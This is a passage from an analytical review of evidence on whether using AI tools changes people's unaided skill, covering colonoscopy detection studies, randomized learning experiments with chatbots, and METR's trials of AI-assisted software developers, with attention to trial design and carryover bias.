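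In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the patients without AI. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in the unaided group and 16 in the AI group. It adds that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference to whether a doctor sees them, and attributes the gap to differences between the patients that the matching had not removed.

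That defence is reasonable, but if the unaided group contained sicker patients, it may also have contained more adenomas, and a high unaided detection rate would then be weaker evidence that the doctors had kept their skills. The reply also concedes that, because the doctors used both kinds of room, it is difficult to separate the direct effect of AI from skills they had gained through it.

Another study suggests that doctors can learn from AI during their training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group had a combined detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera,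 though this figure was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors may have learned from frequent alerts to examine the lining in detail. With only three doctors in each group, the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training, and having 6,000 patients doesn't reduce that uncertainty. But the AI was the same product as in Poland, so if both results are right, its effect depends on when in a career a doctor starts to use it.

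### Whether the loss fades

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose skill only while they regularly use AI, and recover it some time after they stop. This could reconcile their results with the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working unaided on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether.

This would make sense if AI affects attention rather than knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular users come to rely on the software and become less focused and less motivated when they have to decide without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022). According to Zhou, people's eyes in that experiment travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when detection software was in use. A person who waits for the software to draw a box has less reason to scan the whole screen.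 Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected support from AI.

In both experiments, the participants had the software or expected to have it. The doctors in Poland could see that the system was off, so the explanation holds only if their narrower gaze persisted out of habit on the days they worked unaided. Nobody appears to have tested this by tracking the eyes of regular users during unaided colonoscopies.

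The Japanese results count against the reconciliation. According to Okumura's reply, the doctors there performed both AI-assisted and unaided colonoscopies throughout the three years. If alternating use caused a loss of about a fifth, it should have appeared in their unaided work. The loss might last only for the first few months, until doctors adapt, or it might depend on the centre, but no study has shown either.

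The Norwegian data could provide a more direct test. For the experienced doctors, the average unaided colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average AI-assisted one, so a loss that faded within weeks would hardly affect the average for the phase. Comparing each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies after the removal of AI with the later ones might reveal such a loss, but Pedersen and colleagues report only a single rate per doctor for the whole phase.

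If the loss fades within a few weeks, a washout of a month or two could protect a crossover trial from carryover. It would not help a trial that switches between AI and no AI from day to day, because the doctors would never go without the software long enough for the loss to fade.

### Whether earlier trials had weakened control groups

Budzyń and colleagues conclude that their results also affect how to interpret randomized trials, which treat colonoscopy without AI as the standard of care. If the doctors in those trials were also using AI, their unaided detection may have been lower than in everyday practice. Part of the measured benefit of AI would then be a loss in the control group. Zhou reports that in a 2024 analysis of 44 such trials with more than 36,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't, a difference of 8 points.

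The amount of this difference that skill loss could explain depends on how many control procedures were done by doctors who were using AI at the time. The next table assumes that each of these doctors loses as much as the Polish doctors appeared to. That loss could be a fixed 6 percentage points or a fixed proportion, about 21% of the doctor's normal rate. The proportional loss would be larger in the pooled trials, because the unaided rate there was higher than in Poland.

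| Share of control procedures by doctors using AI | AI's benefit over unexposed doctors, if they lose 6 points | The same, if they lose 21% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| One quarter | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| One half | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| All | 2.0 | −1.9 |

Skill loss could thus explain most or all of the pooled benefit, but only if nearly all the control procedures were done by doctors who had used AI long enough to lose as much skill as the Polish doctors did. Zhou objects that the hypothesis is hard to support without examining each trial's design, including whether the doctors performing the control procedures had been exposed to AI.

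Published summaries rarely contain this information. Altal and colleagues pooled five trials with trainees and other less experienced endoscopists, and found a detection rate of 46.2% with AI and 38.2% without it. They listed the number of doctors in each trial, from 6 to 22, but not how many control procedures each doctor performed. Four trials randomized patients and one randomized rooms and days, so the same doctors probably worked both with and without AI. Three trials did not report whether the doctors had used detection software before. In another, the doctors had trained on the system beforehand, and in the last, eight novices had no reported experience with it.

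The doctors in these five trials performed an average of about 18 to 33 AI-assisted colonoscopies each, compared with 39 or more in Poland, and they had done only some of these by the time of the average control procedure. A gradual loss of skill would have had little time to develop. The novices had hardly any unaided skill to lose, so the hypothesis fits them poorly, although AI could have slowed their learning.

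The Norwegian study allows a better test because its first phase measured doctors before they had used the software. The share of patients in whom the less experienced doctors found polyps rose by 7.6 percentage points with AI. A weakened control group cannot explain that gain. Practice probably does not explain it either, because in an analysis that adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure, the gain disappeared after AI was removed. The experienced doctors did no better with AI than before, as Budzyń and colleagues' hypothesis would predict.

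Studies of AI in routine care also give the hypothesis some support. Pedersen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of non-randomized studies that found no significant benefit. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Australian centre had a detection rate of 52.6% before it introduced AI and 52.1% afterwards. Carryover cannot lower an unaided rate measured before the AI arrived. If alternating use had lowered detection in the randomized trials' control groups, we would therefore expect before-and-after studies to show a smaller benefit than the trials.

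But Rao and colleagues list other reasons for the gap, such as better bowel preparation in trials and doctors who know that researchers are watching them. In their own study at another Australian hospital, by contrast, the detection rate rose from 29.0% to 41.9% among four doctors who used AI for most but not all of their colonoscopies. The researchers did not separate these doctors' aided and unaided procedures, so detection could have fallen in the unaided ones, but only if a very large gain in the aided ones outweighed the fall.

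The evidence therefore does not justify subtracting 6 points from the results of earlier trials. The hypothesis is most plausible for trials in which experienced doctors switched frequently between the two conditions over several months, and least plausible for those in which novices used AI a few dozen times.

### Planning the next colonoscopy trials

When planning a new trial in which experienced endoscopists alternate between AI and no AI, it is reasonable to allow for a loss of 0 to 6 points in unaided detection. The upper end is the Polish estimate, but the Norwegian and Japanese results make a loss of less than 3 points more likely. If such a trial found a same-period difference of 8 points, the adoption effect could be anything from 2 to 8 points. Trainees might instead learn from the AI. If their unaided detection rose by 5 points, the margin by which Orzeszko's AI-trained doctors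 outperformed their colleagues, the same 8-point difference would mean an adoption effect of 13 points.

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said that more studies are needed to confirm the loss (Lenharo 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Budzyń and colleagues ask for prospective work such as randomized crossover trials.

The Polish study was part of ACCEPT, a trial far larger than anything published so far. According to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, ACCEPT began in November 2021 and is to include about 220,000 people in Europe and Japan, of whom 10,000 had joined by April 2024. CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*, a report on the project for the European Commission, reports that an interim analysis of the Polish pilot in September 2022 supported continuing, but the results were unpublished.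 The full trial does not appear to have reported detection rates yet.

Doctors in ACCEPT alternate between AI days and unaided days, so any carryover will remain in the comparison however large the trial is. The trial's gradual expansion may be more useful, because centres in different countries are joining at different times. If each centre recorded its detection rates and withdrawal times for several months before switching the AI on, researchers could see whether unaided detection falls each time a centre starts using AI or fell only in Poland in the winter when screening stopped.

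## Judging the likely carryover: education and learning experiments

The colonoscopy studies had no randomly chosen group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so they left it unclear whether AI had changed the doctors' skills. Many education trials do have a randomly chosen group that works without AI, so they measure carryover directly. Researchers randomly assign people to practice with or without an AI, then give everyone the same test without it. The difference between the groups on that test is Y(0,h) − Y(0,0), the change in unaided skill, where h is a session or two of AI-assisted practice.

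Because the comparison group practiced unaided, people who used the AI can fall behind it without forgetting anything. Most participants had used chatbots before the trial, so the results show the effect of some additional AI use on a particular skill, not the effect of years of use.

### Experiments that found a loss

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with a total of 1,222 American adults. Some participants worked through 5 to 12 problems with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others worked alone. In the trials that used fraction problems, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and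 their pay did not depend on their answers.

Those with the chatbot solved more problems while they had it. The table shows what happened minutes later, when nobody had it.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

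The first trial probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but participants with the chatbot could reach 3 by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 control participants but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost many of its weakest members. If the excluded people had been kept and had all scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

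In the repeat, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the exclusion rates were nearly equal. The loss shrank to about 6 points, with an interval from 1 to 12, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The 6-point estimate is the best of the three because it comes from the largest sample and the fairest comparison.

In each trial, the extra skips account for only about half of the missing solutions, so people who had used AI also gave more wrong answers. Ten minutes of AI use is unlikely to make adults forget how to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow by comparison. Practice may also have helped the control participants, who had just solved a dozen similar problems themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake.

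School students showed a loss of similar size when their grades depended on the work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. In each of four 90-minute sessions, held in about fifty classes at a Turkish school, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practice with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a tutor version of it, or only their books and notes. The tutor version had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but not the full answer.

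Students who used either version of the chatbot did much better in practice but no better on the exam. On a 100-point scale, students with only their books averaged 28 in practice and 32 on the exam. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 14 points (48%) and the tutor version raised them by 36 points (127%). On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points (17%) lower than the book group, with an interval from 1 to 10 points lower. Those who had used the tutor version scored 0.4 points lower, with an interval from 3 points lower to 2 points higher.

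Students with the plain chatbot learned less but did not think they had, and students with the tutor version wrongly thought it had improved their exam performance. A researcher who asked participants whether the AI had affected their skills would therefore have missed the loss in the first group and recorded a gain in the second that had not occurred.

### Experiments that found a gain

University students who used an ordinary chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar topic did better afterwards, when working without it. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They allowed AI in half the computer rooms, where they provided a ChatGPT account, and forbade it in the other half. About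 two-thirds of the students who were allowed to use AI did so.

Everyone then took a short test unaided. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later, on a new test, they were still 5.1 points ahead of the control group's 49.5%. Both differences are 0.27 standard deviations and statistically significant. Some of the first difference came from cheating, which Contractor and Reyes estimate accounts for about a third of it at most. Proctors' observations and the students' own reports showed more rule-breaking in the AI group.

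When students had AI, the overall rating of their essays rose by only 0.17 standard deviations, which could be chance. A week later all the students wrote a second essay unaided, and those who had been allowed AI for the first received higher marks for style and clarity (0.30 standard deviations) and for relevance to the question (0.26). Their three other ratings and overall mark were also higher, but not significantly. The evidence for better writing is therefore weaker than the evidence for better knowledge.

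Medical students also learned from a diagnostic AI. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the use of AI in training and in practice separately. In the first experiment, 336 students with no radiology experience attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten lung scans. For half of them, the instructor's material included the AI's markings, measurements and estimated probability of cancer. The students then judged 30 new scans, and half of each workshop group could see the AI's output for these scans.

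| | Judged the 30 scans unaided | Judged them with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI material | 68% correct | 75% |
| Workshop with AI material | 71% | 81% |

The carryover from the workshop is the 3-point difference in the unaided column, with an interval from 0 to 6. But the same students caught about 5 percentage points fewer of the cancers, a borderline significant difference. Their accuracy rose mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. One experience with an AI can therefore improve unaided work on one measure and worsen it on another, and a trial that recorded only accuracy would show only the improvement.

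The second experiment, with 240 other students, is closer to what happens inside a trial of AI assistance. One group judged 15 scans with the AI and then 15 more without it. On the last 15, they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for students who had never had the AI (a difference of 10 points, interval 6 to 14), and they also caught more of the cancers. This is a surprisingly large gain from 15 scans. These beginners did better than the AI itself, which was right on 83% of the full set, although the last 15 scans may have been easier than the rest.

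### Errors that outlast the AI

People can also learn mistakes from an AI that is usually right. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people decided whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or more light cells, which supposedly revealed a disease. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures, 50 of them correctly. It mislabelled all ten pictures that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

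In an experiment with 199 participants, people who saw the labels misjudged this kind of picture 35% of the time, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the labels were removed, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone throughout. They made almost no errors on the other pictures. They also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. This counts as skill loss as defined here because unaided work got worse, but the participants had probably learned something rather than forgotten how to do the task. Vicente and Matute also consider whether people were slow to start looking carefully again, but that explanation fits the results for the evenly mixed pictures less well.

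When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the Turkish students' practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Each exam problem had a matching practice problem, so they could check whether students did worse on the exam where the chatbot had been less reliable. Its errors in reasoning clearly lowered practice scores but had no significant effect on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude from this, and from the students' messages, which mostly asked for the answer, that students copied without learning much.

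Their estimates allow for some effect of the errors. For problems that the chatbot always answered correctly, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. At the chatbot's average error rates, its mistakes would account for the remaining 2 points or so. The result may differ from the one with the tissue pictures because of the kind of error. People can learn a rule from a tool that always mislabels one recognisable type of case, but not from a chatbot that goes wrong in different ways on different problems.

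People who use the same AI might also come to make the same mistakes, which would make second opinions less useful. He and colleagues tested this by simulating panels of three students who decided by majority. On the last 15 scans of their second experiment, panels of students who had never had AI were 5 points less accurate than they would have been if their errors had been independent. For students who had used the AI on earlier scans, the gap was 3 points. Using the AI had not led students to share more mistakes, at least not enough to affect the panels.

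Warnings may reduce inherited errors. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong later misjudged 7% of the critical pictures unaided, compared with 19% of students who read nothing about its accuracy. With about 60 students in each group, that difference could be due to chance. In a later experiment, people who received a general warning still made more errors than people who had never had the AI. Because instructions may change the carryover, a trial should give participants the same instructions that users of the tool will get.

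### Answers or explanations

The most common explanation for the conflicting results is that people lose skill when the AI does the work for them and learn when it gives explanations. Much of the evidence for this comes from grouping participants by how they chose to use the AI.

In the repeated fractions trial, 61% of participants with the chatbot reported using it mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. On the final problems, those who took answers solved 65%, those who took hints 76%, and those who ignored the chatbot 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Only the people who took answers scored well below the control group, but taking answers may not explain the whole gap, because these groups must have differed to begin with. The people who ignored the chatbot worked unaided, just like the control group, yet outscored it by 12 points. A pretest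 of three easy problems had found no significant differences, but it was evidently too crude to detect them. Random assignment supports an estimated average loss of about 7 points among everyone who used the chatbot (the overall loss of 6 points divided by the 88% who used it), but it cannot show how much of that loss came from taking answers.

Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort students by their chat records. This avoids relying on students' memory, but the students still chose how to use the chatbot. About half of the AI users had worked with it, mostly asking for explanations, and a third had it do the work. A week later, essays by those who had worked with the chatbot were 0.22 standard deviations better than the control group's, and essays by those who had it do the work were 0.02 better. Neither difference is statistically significant, and with a few dozen students at most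 in each group, the gap between the two groups is uncertain too. The students who handed over the work also showed no loss on the later test, with an estimated effect of +0.19. One reason may be that they had ChatGPT draft an essay, while the test asked about facts and concepts that they could still pick up from reading. In the fractions trial, by contrast, people handed over the same skill that the researchers then tested.

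Randomly assigning the kind of help gives better evidence. The Turkish trial did this, and the tutor version largely avoided the loss. But that version differed from the plain chatbot in two ways, because it gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), a study with 274 participants, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received no help improved by about 2%. This shows that people can learn from an AI's explanations when they cannot use it in another way, but not what they would do with an ordinary chatbot.

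Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, randomized advice about how to use an AI. All the students in an econometrics course in Chile could use a course chatbot, and before the final exam about half of them received three emails that recommended asking for step-by-step reasoning, generating practice questions and checking the answers. Among 289 students, the emails raised exam grades by about 0.2 standard deviations and the pass rate from 65% to 77%. Earlier emails, sent before the midterm, only encouraged students to use the chatbot, and their estimated effect on grades was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.28.

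The emails raised the share of students who reported using the chatbot mostly as a tutor by 10 percentage points. Students who switched from seeking answers to learning can't plausibly account for the whole effect, because each would have had to improve by about 2 standard deviations. More likely, students who already used the chatbot as a tutor did so more effectively, or the emails prompted them to do more practice questions. Gallegos also had no group without AI, so the trial shows that advice improved results among students with access, but not whether access itself helped or harmed them.

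The randomized evidence as a whole supports a limited version of the explanation. An AI that withholds answers is less likely to harm learning than one that supplies them. Whether people benefit from unrestricted use of a chatbot also depends on other factors.

### New or familiar skills

The gains came from people who were new to the task. The medical students had never read a lung scan, and the Middlebury students answered only 30% of questions correctly beforehand. The online participants, by contrast, already knew how to handle fractions and read a passage. People with no skill at a task have none to lose, and almost any correct information will help them. This also fits the colonoscopy results, where the apparent loss was among very experienced doctors.

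But the Turkish students were far from expert, averaging about a third of the marks on the exam, and they did worse after using AI. The programmers in the next section, who used AI while learning an unfamiliar tool, also did worse on a later test. In the Middlebury experiment, the students with the lowest grades gained least, about 0.05 standard deviations, although the subgroups were small. Novices have more to learn, but they won't necessarily learn it from an AI.

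The feedback available to the unaided group may matter as much. In the lung-scan experiment, the procedure that He and colleagues describe gave unaided students no feedback on their diagnoses. Students with AI saw its probability, which acted as a mostly correct answer key, but they still had to look at the scan and decide. In the fractions trials, everyone saw the solution after a mistake, so the control group got answers as well as practice. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying feedback and AI separately, but a trial's designer could ask whether people working unaided normally find out if they were right.

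### Immediate or delayed tests

The timing of the tests does not seem to explain why some studies found losses and others found gains. The losses all appeared within a class period, while Contractor and Reyes also tested a week later, so AI use could have caused a brief slump in effort followed by lasting learning. But their students were already ahead on the test taken right after the session, and He and colleagues also found gains immediately. The pooled analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026) found no significant difference in effect by length of AI use, type of task or model version, though such differences are hard to rule out by comparing separate studies.

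A loss may fade with time, but none of the trials that found one retested the same people after days or weeks of unaided work. A loss caused by impatience might disappear after a night's sleep, while one caused by missed practice would remain until people caught up. It is also unclear whether the lung-scan gains last, since the students finished the experiment in one sitting.

Contractor and Reyes gave students a fixed session with little else to do, so those who spent less time writing spent more time reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many would have finished early instead. The experiment measured what students learned from about half an hour with AI, but students who use AI to halve their study time could learn less overall.

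### Planning for carryover of unknown sign

The table gathers the unaided results. Positive numbers mean that people who had used AI did better than people who had not.

| Study | Earlier AI use | Test | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fractions trial | 11 problems | Minutes later | −6 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading trial | 5 problems | Minutes later | −13 |
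| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice in class | Same class session | −5 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor version | Practice in class | Same class session | 0 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Same day; a week later | +7; +5 |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | 15 scans | Next 15 scans | +10 |
| Vicente and Matute (2023), pictures the AI had mislabelled | 60 pictures | Minutes later | −13 |

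A short trial therefore doesn't protect against carryover. For work resembling these tasks, it is reasonable to allow for a single session changing later unaided performance by about 10 points in either direction. Suppose an AI's true adoption effect is 10 points. If all the unaided work in a trial came from people who had recently used the AI, the measured difference could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

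Vicente and Matute's third experiment shows the distortion in actual data. Its 197 participants worked both with and without the AI, and half began with it. In the first phase, people with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical pictures and people without it 7%, so the AI raised the error rate by 30 points. After the switch, the error rate rose from 7% to 37% among people who gained the AI, but fell only from 37% to 33% among those who lost it. Averaged over both phases, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 20% without it, a 17-point difference that understates the first-phase effect by almost half.

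The direction of carryover is somewhat predictable. A loss is more likely if the AI supplies finished answers to problems that people could otherwise solve and would learn from. Learning is more likely if the work is new to them, the AI is usually right, and they also have to make their own judgment. But these patterns come from a few experiments that differed in many ways at once, so neither is firm enough to justify correcting a result in only one direction.

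A small pilot will seldom estimate carryover precisely enough to show its size or direction. Unaided scores in the repeated fractions trial had a standard deviation of about 34 points. With 50 people in each group, the estimated carryover would have a margin of error of about 13 points, which is larger than most of the effects in the table. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point loss. If the main trial is smaller than that, its designers will usually have to choose a design that keeps carryover out of the comparison without knowing whether it would have raised or lowered scores.

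## Judging the likely carryover: software and other work

Many programmers use AI every day, often on code they know well, so classroom or online experiments lasting an hour or two are a weak guide to how their unaided work has changed. METR's two trials with open-source developers look more relevant, but both compare the same people with and without AI, and neither measured how those developers would work if they had never used it. Evidence on carryover comes from smaller experiments with programmers and from a customer-support company whose AI sometimes broke down. Some of it suggests that using AI improves later unaided work, while other results suggest that it makes that work worse.

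### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to allow or disallow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they chose, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. When AI was disallowed, they could use search engines but no generative AI. They did the tasks in any order and reported how long each one took.

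Some tasks take minutes and others many hours, so simple averages would be noisy. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation instead:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + error

T is the actual time, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the unaided time. The coefficient β compares the two conditions among tasks with the same forecast, and exp(β) expresses that comparison as a ratio of times. Developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the result could not influence the forecasts.

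Across 246 tasks, work took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People who misjudge the effect of AI this badly are unlikely to notice a modest change in their own unaided speed. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes tools from the first half of 2025.

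Becker and colleagues checked whether developers were getting better at using AI. The slowdown changed little when they left out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks of each developer, and it showed no clear trend over a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor. Beyond 50 hours, tasks seemed to go about 25% faster with AI, but they all came from one developer. A second developer later reported having had more than 100 hours of experience, and including that developer's tasks would have reduced the apparent speedup to about zero.

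These checks track the gap between the conditions, which can change because aided work gets faster or because unaided work gets slower. Becker and colleagues mention that developers' unaided skills may atrophy as they use AI, but a change in unaided speed is not among the 21 possible explanations they examined for the slowdown. Skill loss would have hidden part of the slowdown, while learning from the AI could have contributed to it by making the unaided tasks quicker.

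The trial was also too small to reveal a moderate change in unaided task times. The published interval implies that times for tasks with the same forecast had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the log scale, so a comparison of the first and second halves of the 110 unaided tasks would have a margin of error of roughly 25% in either direction. Developers also chose the order of their tasks, so a trend could reflect which ones they left until last.

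### The late-2025 trial and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began using the same method again. By then, many developers had started to use agents, which are AI tools that carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision. The ten developers who returned from the first trial showed the 18% time saving described earlier, and the 47 new ones saved less.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
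|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR distrusts the later data mainly because some people and tasks are missing from it. For example, one participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The early trial had some of this selection too. Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Becker and colleagues heard no such concerns while recruiting, although one participant later told them that this concern would make a repeat unappealing.

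Some developers in the later trial also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of the unaided tasks. In the early trial, developers failed to complete similar numbers in each condition, seven without AI and six with it. Withholding tasks before the coin toss leaves the comparison fair for the tasks developers do submit. But if they abandon the harder unaided tasks afterward, AI looks less useful than it is even for the submitted tasks, because the remaining unaided tasks are easier than the AI-allowed ones.

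Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. Counting the whole wait would overstate the developer's time on the first task, but counting only the minutes spent giving instructions could leave out real work. METR judged the unfinished tasks and the timing problem less serious than the missing people and tasks.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. TFD then deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, namely that half the relevant tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%. No analysis of the submitted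 tasks can show how much time AI would have saved on tasks that developers did not submit.

### Reluctance to work unaided is not skill loss

One developer in the later trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who have lost no skill may still refuse to work unaided simply because AI is much faster, so the comparison is not necessarily evidence of skill loss.

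Selection removes people and tasks from the comparison, whereas carryover changes the unaided times of those that remain, and the two can push the result in opposite directions. Suppose every task would take 100 minutes for someone who had never used AI. With AI, regular users save 5% of that time on half their tasks and 40% on the other half, so the true adoption effect is a 22.5% saving. The table shows what a task-randomized trial would find if developers withheld half of the tasks with the 40% saving, if regular AI use had changed their unaided speed, or both.

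| Situation | Average minutes with AI | Average minutes unaided | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection or carryover | 77.5 | 100 | 22.5% |
| Selection only | 83.3 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Skill loss only (unaided work takes 10% longer) | 77.5 | 110 | 29.5% |
| Selection and skill loss | 83.3 | 110 | 24.2% |
| Selection and learning (unaided work takes 10% less time) | 83.3 | 90 | 7.4% |

The trial's estimate is close to correct when selection and skill loss are both present, but only because their biases roughly cancel. When selection is combined with learning, the estimate misses two-thirds of the benefit. METR expects the true speedup to be larger than its estimate, but its argument considers only selection. If developers have also lost skill, correcting for the missing tasks would move the estimate further above the adoption effect.

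The METR data do not measure skill loss. They include no developers randomly assigned to go without AI for a long period, and no repeated unaided tests of equal difficulty. The forecasts do not solve this problem, because a developer who has become slower may also forecast longer times, and the equation would then attribute the extra time to harder tasks. Average unaided times are also unreliable, since they could fall just because developers had stopped submitting their longest tasks.

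Researchers would need a list of everything the developers worked on during the trial, including the tasks they withheld, with a forecast for each, to estimate selection. They would need to test people unaided on comparable tasks, and compare them with people randomly assigned not to use AI, to estimate carryover. Even then, selection could hide carryover if the developers who have lost the most skill are the first to refuse unaided work, because those who stay will show little loss.

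METR has proposed six ways forward, which address different parts of these problems. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should reduce refusals, but participants would arrive with the same history of AI use. Assigning fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding any. It would also let researchers compare unaided times across years, if the tasks were equally difficult and new to the participants. Three other proposals use records of AI use, questionnaires and automated tests of agents. None of these three requires anyone to work unaided, so they cannot directly show how well people work without AI.

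The remaining proposal would assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. It is the only one of the six with a control group that goes without AI throughout the trial. METR expects more developers to refuse, because they might have to give up AI completely, and the design also has less statistical power. The control group would still have used AI before the trial. If the trial lasted for months, though, researchers could see whether these developers got faster at unaided work. That would suggest they were recovering skill, if ordinary practice could not explain the improvement.

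### Programmers tested without AI

A few experiments have randomly assigned programmers to different kinds of help, then tested them without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks using Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chatbot that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

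The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also describe the difference as 17%, but the 4.15 points they report on a 27-point quiz equal 15 percentage points. Their effect size implies an interval of about 4 to 27 percentage points for this difference. AI users finished the coding about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 control participants ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

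The largest gap was on the debugging questions. The median control participant ran into three errors while coding, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught the control group how Trio works. That is plausible, though the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately. Programmers who left the coding or debugging to the AI scored below 40% on average, while those who asked for explanations or only asked about concepts scored at least 65%. These subgroups had two to seven members each, and participants chose their own way of using the AI.

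The AI group learned less about Trio rather than forgetting how to use it. The size of the effect on actual programming is unclear because the quiz did not ask anyone to write code. The incentives were also unusual, since participants earned a flat fee and were told to work fast, which may have encouraged them to copy answers. But Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, notes that participants knew a quiz was coming, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

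A similar gap lasted for two days in an experiment with 55 computing students. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave them three short problems in the language C, with either ChatGPT or a web search without generative AI. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code, compared with 69% for the search group. They then answered questions about the problems, their solutions and the programming concepts involved, without access to their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Forty-eight hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%. If AI had only made students briefly impatient, the gap might have closed by then. The students did no unaided coding afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ChatGPT group would also have been worse at writing new code.

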